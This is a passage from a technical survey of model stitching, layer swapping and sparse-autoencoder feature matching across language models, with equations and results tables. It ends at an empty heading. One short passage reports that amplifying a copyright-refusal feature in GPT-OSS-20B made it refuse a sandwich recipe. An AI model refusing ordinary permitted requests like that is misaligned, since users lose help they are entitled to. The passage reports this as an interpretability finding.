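Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined a small and a large model from each of three families: Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2. The models in a pair share a tokenizer and much of their training data, but the larger one has a longer list of numbers as its state. Let $a$ be the small model's state for a token and $b$ the large model's state for the same token. Chen and colleagues train two affine maps together, $U$ ("up") from small to large and $D$ ("down") from large to small, to minimise four squared errors:

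$$\|U(a)-b\|^2+\|D(b)-a\|^2+\alpha\,\|D(U(a))-a\|^2+\alpha\,\|U(D(b))-b\|^2$$

The first two terms are direct matching, once in each direction. The last two encourage the two maps to be inverses of each other. All four terms have equal weight, because $\alpha = 1$ gave the best balance of the values compared. The loss doesn't include next-token prediction, because that would have required computing gradients through the back parts of both models, which takes much more compute. Training therefore doesn't reward the stitch for pushing the back part into states it never normally reaches. Balogh and Jelasity objected to task loss matching because it does reward this.

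Chen and colleagues choose the cut by fixing a layer in the small model and finding the layer in the large model whose states correlate best with it. Their measure, SVCCA, reduces each set of states to its main directions, finds the pairs of directions that correlate most strongly and averages the correlations. In Gemma-2, this matched layer 20 of the 2B model with layer 33 of the 9B model, both about three-quarters of the way through. The cuts in the other two families are at or before the middle. The researchers trained the maps on 180,000 web texts, and the table gives the next-token loss on another thousand. In the last column, one map converts the large model's state to the small model's space and the other converts it back before the large model finishes the computation.

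| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small → large | Large → small | Large → down → up → large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

With Gemma-2 2B in front and Gemma-2 9B behind, the loss is 3.28, which is 0.92 (39%) above the 9B model's own 2.36. The right token gets about 2.5 times less probability than from the 9B model alone. With the order reversed, the loss is 2.73, only 0.21 (8.3%) above the 2B model's own 2.52, and the right token gets about 1.2 times less probability than from the 2B model alone.

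Chen and colleagues argue that the weaker model limits the result. When the 2B model comes first, the 9B model's last layers receive only what the 2B model has extracted from the text. If the 2B model's state doesn't encode who "she" refers to, for example, an affine map can't add that information. When the 2B model comes last, the incoming state may contain better information, but the maps were fitted to reproduce the 2B model's own states, so even a perfect fit would give only the 2B model's own loss. Bansal and colleagues trained the stitch on labels in their image experiments, so a better front part could improve a weaker back part, an improvement that direct matching rules out.

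This can't be the whole explanation. If the 9B model's last layers could fully use the 2B model's states, the hybrid should do about as well as the 2B model alone. The GPT-2 pair comes within 0.01 of the equivalent standard, but the Gemma hybrid falls short by 0.76. The affine map must therefore fail to convert some useful information in the 2B model's states into the form the 9B model uses. The smaller width of the 2B state explains at most part of the gap, because mapping a 9B state to that width and back worsens the result by only 0.30, although this test is favourable because training explicitly rewarded the round trip. None of the six one-way hybrids did better than the weaker of the two models it was built from.

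### Which features cross the stitch

Affine maps in both directions are enough to move a sparse autoencoder from the small model to the large one. Suppose feature $i$ of the small model's SAE has detection direction $e_i$, output direction $d_i$ and threshold term $\beta_i$. To use it on a large-model state, one translates the state down, applies the SAE and translates the result up. With $U(a) = Pa + p$ and $D(b) = Qb + q$, the feature's activation becomes

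$$f_i = \sigma\big(e_i\cdot(Qb+q)+\beta_i\big) = \sigma\big((Q^{\top}e_i)\cdot b + (e_i\cdot q+\beta_i)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero. This is simply another SAE feature, with detection direction $Q^{\top}e_i$ and output direction $Pd_i$, so the translation disappears into the weights.

The transferred SAEs are much less accurate than the originals. The share of variance they leave unexplained rises from 0.21 to 0.42 in Gemma-2, from 0.11 to 0.39 in GPT-2 and from 0.17 to 0.52 in Pythia. One reason is that they can represent only as many independent directions as the small model has. They are more useful as a starting point for further training. On the Pythia pair, Chen and colleagues reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than from a random start. That saving accounts for the stitch, which takes about 1% as much computation as a full SAE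 training run, but not for training the small model's SAE.

To find out which features transfer well, Chen and colleagues had another language model change the content of sentences while keeping their structure. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A feature that is active in every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, counts as structural, and all others count as semantic. For each feature, they multiplied its activation by its direct contribution to the logit of the actual next token, then correlated the results between the two models. On the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. They suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while the core language mechanisms stay similar.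 Their score includes a feature's direct effect on the readout but not its effects through the layers between the cut and the readout, so it doesn't test whether those layers use the feature in the same way.

Two SAE features in GPT-2 small, called "entropy features", make the model less certain without changing its ranking of the tokens. Their vectors are large and lie almost entirely in directions the readout ignores, so they hardly favour any particular token. But they lengthen the state, and the rescaling step before the readout then shrinks all the logits together. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, both features still had large activations and still pointed in directions that its readout ignores. This checks only their geometry, and a stronger test would be to change the features and measure the larger model's confidence. Chen and colleagues did intervene on another feature, which makes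 a later attention head idle in GPT-2 small. It does the same to a head in GPT-2 medium but, oddly, also makes a different head more active.

Their steering experiment made the Gemma-2 models answer English prompts in another language. The steering vector is the average state on text in the target language minus the average state on English text, and the up or down map transfers it to the other model. The table shows how many of 163 responses were in the target language, for some of the 20 languages tested.

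| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

German and Spanish transferred almost perfectly in both directions, while Hungarian and Latvian failed even where the receiving model's own vector worked. Transfer was generally better for languages common in the web text used to fit the maps. This makes sense, since a map fitted almost entirely to English text has had few examples of Latvian to learn from. The 9B model's own French vector rarely worked, but the one transferred from the 2B model did, and Italian, Dutch and Portuguese followed the same pattern. So when a model's own vector fails,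 that doesn't show that the model lacks a usable direction.

Vectors for formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the web texts don't contain the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. They computed the formatting vectors at the end of a chat prompt, where these tokens matter most.

### Joining a recurrent model to a Transformer

All of these pairs are Transformers from the same developer. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) joined two models of about 7 billion parameters with different architectures. Tulu-Pythia-6.9b is a Transformer, which uses attention to draw on every earlier token. RWKV-4-Raven-7B is a recurrent model, which updates a fixed-size memory with each token, so its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text.

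Kotama and colleagues use a more elaborate stitch than an affine map. Each model has an encoder that translates its states into a shared space and a decoder that translates them back. They train each decoder to rebuild its own model's states, with some noise added, and the two encoders to produce similar outputs for each token. To get from RWKV to Pythia, they combine RWKV's encoder with Pythia's decoder, a combination that the training loss never measures directly. The same encoders and decoders serve all 32 blocks (layers) of both models and have 268 million parameters, about 2% as many as the two models together. They were trained on 2,075 short passages from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers.

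Kotama and colleagues joined the models after blocks 4, 8, 16 and 24. They number the blocks from 0, so the first hybrid has five blocks from the front model and 27 from the back model. As a control, they also passed a model's state through its own encoder and decoder and back into the same model. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of 2,376 school science questions on which random guessing scores about 25%.

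| Cut after block | RWKV → Pythia | RWKV → RWKV (control) | Pythia → RWKV | Pythia → Pythia (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.6% | 62.8% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| 8 | 59.0% | 59.8% | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| 16 | 48.6% | 54.8% | 57.5% | 57.4% |
| 24 | 47.0% | 52.2% | 59.6% | 59.4% |
| Front model alone | 61.8% | 61.8% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Back model alone | 65.3% | 61.8% | 61.8% | 65.3% |

Every hybrid did far better than chance and significantly worse than Pythia alone. The same was true on SciQ, a second set of science questions. One hybrid (RWKV → Pythia, cut after block 4) beat RWKV alone on SciQ, by 70.9% to 67.0%.

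Accuracy falls steadily as the cut moves deeper with RWKV in front, but dips and then partly recovers with Pythia in front. The stitch recovers nearly the same share of the variance in Pythia's states from RWKV's at all four cuts (between 0.555 and 0.575), so less accurate translation at deeper blocks doesn't explain this. A deeper cut also runs more of the front model's blocks, which helps when Pythia is in front because it is the better model. But the deepest RWKV → Pythia hybrid scores 47.0%, far below RWKV alone, so the difference in model quality doesn't fully explain the decline.

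The controls suggest instead that encoding RWKV's deeper states loses information that accounts for little variance but matters for answering. Between the first cut and the last, accuracy drops by 12.6 points for RWKV → Pythia and by 10.6 for RWKV → RWKV, but by less than 3 points in both columns where Pythia supplies the state. So most of the drop depends on which model supplies the state, and hardly any on which one receives it. An incompatibility between RWKV's states and Pythia's late layers would not have lowered accuracy in the RWKV → RWKV control. On SciQ, the RWKV → Pythia hybrid loses almost 20 points and the RWKV control about 11, so incompatibility may add to the loss there.

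A comparison with affine maps also suggests that RWKV's states are harder to translate than Pythia's. An affine map fitted separately at each cut gave almost the same accuracy as the full stitch from Pythia to RWKV, but its accuracy was 8 to 23 points lower from RWKV to Pythia across the two question sets.

The deepest cut, after 25 blocks of Pythia, is the most relevant to late layers. RWKV's last seven blocks and readout get 59.6% of the questions right, and Pythia's own last seven get 59.4% from a state that has been through the same encoder. On SciQ the figures are 69.9% and 70.1%. Judged by accuracy, the late layers of a recurrent model and a Transformer look interchangeable, but they may contribute little on these questions. When Kotama and colleagues sent Pythia's state after block 24 straight to Pythia's readout, skipping the last seven blocks, ARC-Easy accuracy was about 2 points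 lower than the hybrid's, not a significant difference. Similar accuracy also doesn't mean that the models get the same questions right.

At the earliest cut, the back model accounts for almost all of the hybrid's performance. Five blocks of Pythia followed by RWKV score about the same as RWKV alone, while the same five blocks connected straight to Pythia's readout score 26.8%, close to chance. The hybrids' writing also resembles the back model's. Asked for the capital of France, RWKV alone and the hybrid ending in RWKV both wrote just "Paris.", while Pythia alone and the hybrid ending in Pythia both wrote a full sentence. There were only four such prompts, but the resemblance is expected because 27 of the 32 blocks come from the back model.

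The hybrids did much worse on text unlike Alpaca. Kotama and colleagues measured this by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Here are the results for the cut after block 4:

| Text | RWKV alone | Pythia alone | RWKV → Pythia | Pythia → RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.4 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Wikipedia | 11.3 | 16.2 | 93.9 | 45.0 |

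An affine map fitted to Wikipedia text lowered the 45.0 to 21.7, removing about half of the extra loss relative to RWKV alone. Much of the damage in that direction therefore seems to come from training the original stitch on such narrow material. In the other direction, the affine map did no better than the original stitch.

Kotama and colleagues chose the pair to make success likely. The two models share a tokenizer, number of blocks and width, both were trained on The Pile, and their instruction data overlap. However, blocks with the same number aren't natural counterparts. Their raw states have an average CKA of only 0.05, and an RWKV block was most similar to the Pythia block with the same number in just 2 of 32 cases. The stitch created the correspondence it uses, so the experiment shows that a translation exists for this pair, but not that the two models arrange their computation in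 the same order.

### A close match that destroyed the answers

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tested whether one language model could continue from another's intermediate states. Both models received a passage and a question whose answer requires combining several facts. Zhang and Xin used a linear map to translate Pythia-160M's states from two-thirds of the way through the model, then inserted them at the same relative depth in Pythia-410M, which generated the answer. The translated states appeared to fit well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to Pythia-410M's own states. The table shows how often the output contained the right answer across 396 questions.

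| State that Pythia-410M continues from | Correct |
|---|---|
| Its own | 8.8% |
| Its own plus a small translated vector | 9.3% |
| A blend of its own and the translated state | 4.9% |
| The translated state, rescaled to normal length | 0.8% |
| The translated state as it comes out of the map | 0.3% |
| The translated state of a different question | 0.6% |
| A random vector of normal length | 0% |

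The gain from adding a small vector is well within the margin of error. Full replacement eliminated almost all the correct answers, and states from the wrong question did about as well as states from the right one, so hardly any usable information about the question reached the receiver. Removing the receiver's own state and putting it back left accuracy unchanged, so a fault in the insertion procedure can't explain the loss.

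Both models are tiny by current standards, and the receiver alone answered only 35 of the 396 questions correctly (8.8%). It scored 8.3% when Zhang and Xin had the smaller model send what it had understood in ordinary text, so the sender may have had nothing useful to communicate. The experiment therefore can't show whether a capable model's reasoning could survive translation. It does show that a translated state can have a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the native one and still cut the receiver's correct answers from 35 to at most three, a drop too large to be noise.

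A cosine similarity of 0.97 is also weaker evidence of a close match than it seems. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by about 23% of their length, and the difference may lie in directions that later layers use. Whatever all states have in common also raises cosine similarity. In Kotama and colleagues' shared space, a component that was the same for every token made up 65% of the squared length, and including it raised the correlation between the two models from 0.90 to 0.97. Zhang and Xin's map also explained 88% of the variance in the normalised states, so it captured more than a constant, but evidently not enough.

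### Why the results differ

These experiments differ in several ways at once, and nobody has varied the differences one at a time. The most important may be the task. Chen and colleagues' Pythia hybrid, with the 70M model in front of the 160M one, raised the loss from 3.14 to 3.99. With that increase, each correct token gets about 2.3 times less probability on average, and a three-token answer gets about 13 times less. A hybrid can therefore seem only moderately worse on web text but fail almost completely when it has to write a specific answer. Multiple-choice scores are even less sensitive to this damage. Kotama and colleagues took the option with the highest average log-probability per token as the hybrid's answer, so a hybrid that gives all four options lower probability can still rank them correctly.

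Scale is another difference. Zhang and Xin trained their map on native states shrunk to length 1, and its outputs had an average length of 0.85, while the receiver's own states averaged 68.7. The later layers add vectors sized for a long state, which would swamp such a short one. Rescaling the outputs fixed their length but recovered only two more answers. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps to states at their original scale. Kotama and colleagues restored the normal average and spread of each of the 4,096 numbers separately. This correction is finer than a single scale factor and may have helped, but they didn't test it in isolation.

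Depth alone doesn't explain the failure. Zhang and Xin inserted their states at two-thirds of the depth, and both the Gemma-2 hybrids and the deepest Pythia → RWKV hybrid worked to some extent at three-quarters. Zhang and Xin conclude that a stitch should be trained on how well the receiver can use a state, as well as on how closely the state matches. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Kotama and colleagues trained through the receiver either, so the training objective can't explain why the three results differ, but changing it might improve all of them.

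*LatentPort* (Villani, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Qwen3.5 4B read 4,096 tokens of a document and passed its memory to Qwen3.5 9B, which continued from there without reading the document itself. These models combine attention with recurrent layers, so the memory has two parts. Villani's best method translated the attention memory and copied the recurrent memory unchanged, which left the loss 0.105 higher than when the 9B model had read the document. A small correction, trained to make the 9B model's predictions match its normal ones, reduced the gap to 0.076. This result was slightly better than letting the 4B model continue by itself. Memory from the wrong document was worse than no memory.

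Reconstruction error was again a poor guide in Villani's results, where a learned map for the recurrent memory had a lower error than plain copying but led to worse predictions. It is surprising that copying works at all, and Villani suggests that the two sibling models partly share coordinates. The task is easier than stitching in one respect, because the 9B model runs all its own layers on each new token and only the memory comes from the other model.

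Training through the receiver has a drawback when the aim is to compare models. Tedeschini, in *Investigating Mechanistic Interpretability in Large Language Models Through Model Stitching Across Architectures*, joined models from different developers at 70–80% of their depth and trained the stitch on the next-token loss. In the main version, an affine map connected SAE features in the front model to SAE features in the back model. The loss was 35–46% higher than the back model's own, similar to the 39% increase Chen and colleagues reported within the Gemma-2 family. This only worked on 32-token passages that both tokenizers split the same way. On other text, the loss rose above 10, compared with about 12 for guessing at random among all tokens.

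Results on standard tests varied a lot between pairs. When Tedeschini trained the whole stitch as one block, the hybrid of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B picked the most plausible continuation of a text 66% of the time, against 71% for Qwen2.5-3B alone. On MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, Llama-3-8B in front of Gemma-2-2B scored 56%, above the 52% for Gemma alone. Qwen2.5-7B in front of the same back part scored only 19%, and Tedeschini found no explanation for this.

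One variant resulted from a configuration error. Each model numbers the tokens in its vocabulary, and the stitch was trained on the front model's numbering although the back model produced the output. If "Paris" were token 500 for Llama, Qwen's readout would have to favour its own token 500, which might be a piece of computer code. The Llama–Qwen hybrid still chose the right continuation in 49% of cases, about twice the rate expected by chance. Read in Qwen's own vocabulary, the output was nonsense, so Qwen can't have been using its late layers in the usual way. Plots show the translated states in a separate cluster from Qwen's native ones. Balogh and Jelasity found the same problem in image classifiers, and the result resembles Smith and colleagues' experiment with shifted digit labels. Training a stitch through the receiver can make a better hybrid while weakening the evidence that the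 two models compute alike.

### Matching layers, and where fine-tuned models differ

The stitches described so far connect one layer to one other layer, which may be too simple. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) found that alignments drawing on several source layers performed substantially better than one-to-one alignments. The best mix of layers also seemed to depend on the input. If so, a computation that one model has finished by a given layer may be spread over several layers in another, and no single pair of layers would mark the same stage of work in both models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) still uses one chosen layer per model but links many models through a shared space. Like Kotama and colleagues' stitch, its method has one encoder and one decoder for each model, so ten models need ten pairs instead of 90 separate maps.

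A base model and its fine-tuned version need no stitch, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and mostly preserves its coordinates. Researchers can therefore swap layers directly and see where a change in behaviour comes from. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, did this with models that had to judge whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. The measure, $d'$, is 0 at chance, positive if the model tends to rate AI texts as more AI-like than human ones, and negative if it tends to get them the wrong way round. In Apertus, a model with 32 layers, fine-tuning on example dialogues reduced $d'$ on textbook summaries from +0.43 to −0.04:

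| First 8 layers | Other 24 layers | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | +0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | +0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |

The early layers determined the result, so fine-tuning had changed more than how the model turns its final state into an answer. OLMo 2, a second model, behaved similarly. Its first six fine-tuned layers produced the full loss of sensitivity even when the upper layers came from the base model.

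The hybrid in the last row of the table performs worse than either of its parents, which is a reason for caution. Laubrock repeated the swaps on factual statements, which both versions judged about equally well, and almost all the hybrids stayed within their parents' range. But the authorship judgements were close to chance and the factual ones far from it, so a small disturbance could reorder the texts in the authorship task. On a second set of texts, short chat messages, the first eight base layers again restored the base model's performance in Apertus, but reproducing the effect of fine-tuning took 16 fine-tuned layers instead of the earlier eight.

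Laubrock also exchanged states at selected positions in the prompt. At layer 16, exchanging the states for the text changed almost nothing, but exchanging those for the question that followed it transferred the difference between the two versions. At that depth, the models represented the text in much the same way but differed in how they used it to answer the question. Two models could therefore have interchangeable late layers and still give different answers, because the difference arises in earlier layers.

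Other changes do depend on the late layers. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to follow instructions settle on their next token later in the network than base models. Of the components swapped between the two versions, the late feed-forward ones (which process each position separately) had the largest effect on this delay. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) compared copies of one base model, each fine-tuned to reason in one of six languages. Fine-tuning had changed the middle layers in largely the same direction across languages, while the changes to the earliest and latest layers were specific to each language. The paper therefore proposes replacing only the middle layers of another language's version with those of the English version.

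A change that fine-tuning produces in a model's late layers may depend on the fine-tuned earlier layers. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) tests this by feeding the fine-tuned late layers the states from the earlier layers of either the original or the fine-tuned model, and measuring how much of the change survives. Published models differed in how much their late changes relied on their own earlier states. Two models fine-tuned to give identical responses also differed in this way, even though the only difference in their training was how the cues in the prompt related to those responses. Late layers that produce the same behaviour in their own models can therefore respond differently to another model's states.

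## Features that recur across models

A stitch carries over a whole internal state, so a successful stitch doesn't show which parts of the two models' states correspond. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow a finer comparison because they describe each state as a short list of active features. Chen and colleagues moved one model's SAE to another through a stitch. Other researchers train a separate SAE on each model, then look for matching features, or train a single dictionary of features for several models at once.

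### Matching features by when they are active

Many recent SAEs are of the TopK type. For a state $x$, a TopK SAE computes

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(E(x-b)+\beta)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Df + b$$

Row $i$ of $E$ is the detection direction of feature $i$, and column $i$ of $D$ is its output direction. ReLU turns negative values into zeros. TopK then keeps the $k$ largest values, perhaps 128 out of 32,768, and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts $E$, $D$, $b$ and $\beta$ to make the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$.

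The numbering of the features is arbitrary. If someone swaps features 3 and 500 by exchanging the two rows of $E$, the two entries of $\beta$ and the two columns of $D$, the reconstruction stays exactly the same. The random starting weights determine which feature ends up in which position, so feature 3 might respond to commas in one SAE and to court cases in another. Comparing directions doesn't help either if the SAEs belong to different models, because the models' coordinates are unrelated. But one can run the same text through both models and compare when the features are active. Here are two features from each of two models on a six-token text:

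| Token | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| May | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| July | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| judges | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If $u_t$ and $v_t$ are the activations of two features on token $t$, and $\bar{u}$ and $\bar{v}$ are their averages, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (u_t-\bar{u})(v_t-\bar{v})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (u_t-\bar{u})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (v_t-\bar{v})^2}}$$

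The correlation is $12/\sqrt{14 \times 12} = 0.93$ for A1 and B2, and −0.29 for A1 and B1. A2 has a correlation of 1.00 with B1 and −0.32 with B2. So A1 matches B2 (months) and A2 matches B1 (judges), even though B1 is twice as active as A2.

Matching each feature to the most similar feature in the other model can pair several features with the same one. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Both methods require activations on the same tokens, so the simplest comparisons use models that share a tokenizer.

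### What matching found

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features across models by correlation, then compared how each model arranges them. If the arrangements are similar and the output directions for "May" and "July" are close together in one model, for example, their partners in the other should be close too. Lan and colleagues measured this similarity with SVCCA, which Chen and colleagues had used to choose where to cut the models.

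The middle layers matched best. Layer 11 of Gemma-2 2B (out of 26) and layer 21 of Gemma-2 9B (out of 42) scored 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The first layer did no better than chance, and late layers scored lower than middle ones. At layer 25 of 32, the features of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.3, although the two models are closely related. Lan and colleagues suggest that late features may be too specific or complex to match well. Murphy and Brostow found the opposite trend with depth, but they measured a different property, the directions that promote given words as output.

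These scores cover only a minority of features, because Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. Usually about 20% of the pairs remained, but only 7% did for the two Llama models. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features, gave 0.195 for the same two Gemma layers. This is far above chance (0.0004), but the detailed arrangement of the features still differs a lot.

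In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M, a Transformer, with Mamba-130M, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. Both were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. The researchers trained an SAE at every layer of both models, ran a million tokens through them and found the most correlated Mamba feature for each Pythia feature. They also ran two controls, one with a second Pythia model trained from a different random seed and one with a second set of SAEs for the original model.

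| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, with SAEs trained from another seed | 0.81 |

By this measure, changing the architecture made barely more difference than retraining the same one. Mamba has twice as many layers, so the search covered twice as many candidates as in the controls, which may have raised its score slightly. Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth. Individual neurons, by contrast, showed almost no correspondence between the two models.

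The average depends a lot on simple features. Pairs with a correlation near 1 mostly responded to a single token, such as a suffix or a punctuation mark. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The two features in such a pair could respond to the same theme but be most active on different examples of it. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning.

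Wang and colleagues also compared how the two models carry out induction, a simple computation. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, a language model tends to predict "Lovelace". In a Transformer, one attention head marks "Lovelace" as the token that came after "Ada". When "Ada" reappears, a second head finds the marked position and raises the logit of "Lovelace".

Mamba has no attention heads. To find out how it performs induction, Wang and colleagues replaced parts of its internal computation with values from a text where a different word followed "Ada", and measured how far the logit of "Lovelace" fell. Replacing the memory of layer 17 (out of 24) caused the largest drop, and the crucial information entered that memory at "wrote", one token after "Lovelace". At that position, a convolution, which mixes the last few tokens, combines "Ada" and "Lovelace" and stores the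 pair. The model retrieves the pair when it reaches the second "Ada". Transformers don't have this one-token delay, and Wang and colleagues don't know why Mamba does. They conclude that both models implement the same algorithm, although they compared the two circuits only qualitatively. This goes further than matching features because it traces how the information leads to an output, but it covers only induction, which is a copying rule.

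Later results suggest that the feature correlations are less general. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, matched separately trained SAEs from four models of between 1 and 2 billion parameters, each from a different developer. The median best correlation was 0.45 between models, compared with 0.77 between SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds. Wang and colleagues had found a much smaller gap, 0.74 against 0.81. Wang's two models shared their training text, and the two studies used different types of SAE, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between their results comes from the models.

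### Two dictionaries for one model

The features an SAE learns depend heavily on its random seed, which limits what any such comparison can show. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. Because both SAEs were trained on the same model, their directions were in the same coordinates, so Paulo and Belrose could match features by direction instead of activation. They matched features once by detection direction and once by output direction, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

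Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds shared only 42% of their 32,768 features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given SAE still appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and an automatic description of it predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to word fragments, often in other languages. So a single SAE misses features that another training run would have found. Larger dictionaries and larger $k$ reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

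Paulo and Belrose also found that older SAE designs, which penalize total activation, are more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used smaller SAEs of the older type and found that more than 90% of features were shared between seeds. Wang and colleagues also used the older type, which helps explain why their control for the SAE seed gave such good results on the same Pythia model.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's states, but that one shouldn't treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly warns in its subtitle that functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

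A failed match between two models is therefore weak evidence that they differ. If a feature in Qwen's SAE has no match in Llama's, Llama may lack the feature, or its SAE may have split the same information into different features. The control also casts doubt on some successful matches. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection, so an earlier finding that features persist between adjacent layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on that choice. Lan and colleagues used SAEs from the same collection, but the shared seed is less of a concern in their comparison of the 2B and 9B models because those models have different coordinates.

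### One dictionary for several models

A dictionary trained on several models at once avoids the matching problem, since feature 3 is the same entry for all of them. The first design of this kind for language models was the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. Leaving out the constant terms, a crosscoder for models A and B computes

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(E^A x^A + E^B x^B)\big), \qquad \hat{x}^A = D^A f, \qquad \hat{x}^B = D^B f$$

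Each feature has one activation shared by both models but a separate output direction in each. Researchers compare the lengths of the two directions using the ratio $\|d_i^A\| / (\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|)$. A ratio near 0.5 means the feature matters about equally to both models, and a ratio near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to A.

This design favours shared features because only a limited number of features can be active at once, and a shared feature reduces the error for both models while an exclusive one reduces it for only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model and forced those features to have no output direction in the other model. They were also the first to use crosscoders on models with different architectures. Earlier work had compared a base model with its fine-tuned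 version.

Different tokenizers make it harder to match states between models. One model may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken extended a window over each model's tokens until both windows contained the same characters. They trained on 100 million pairs of states from the middle layers.

Researchers comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the first feature made Qwen write something like propaganda, and weakening the feature produced a more truthful answer. In a second comparison, they found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B for refusing requests on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut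 butter and jelly sandwich.

To test whether such features were exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken moved the features' directions to the other model through an affine stitch, steered both models and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were. The political and copyright features received the lowest possible similarity rating. This is useful evidence, but a poor stitch would give the same result, as it probably did with Chen and colleagues' Latvian vectors. Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that only the representation is exclusive, and that Llama may well have learned about the concept too. They also report that most features in the reserved parts didn't reflect meaningful differences in behaviour. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five of their training runs and the American one in four, while some narrower features appeared in only two or three.

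Vision researchers developed other kinds of shared dictionary. At each training step, a universal SAE (Thasarathan and colleagues, 2025) computes features from the state of one randomly chosen model and uses them to reconstruct the states of all the models. The models don't have to activate the same features for the same picture. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) adds two constraints to encourage this. Joint selection adds up the feature scores from all models and applies TopK to the total, so every model has to use the same $k$ features. A cross-reconstruction loss trains the features computed from one model to reconstruct the state of another.

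They tested the method on DINO, which learned from pictures alone, and on the separate picture and text encoders of CLIP. For each feature, they took the 50 test items that activated it most in each encoder and counted the objects that the pictures' labels named. Overlap between the counts ranges from 0 to 1. If a feature's top items in one encoder include 30 dogs and 20 balls, and those in another include 20 dogs and 30 balls, the overlap is 40/60, or 0.67. The average depended mostly on joint selection:

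| | With cross-reconstruction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Joint selection | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Separate selection | 0.26 | 0.17 |

A universal SAE scored 0.22 on the same test.

### SharedSAE

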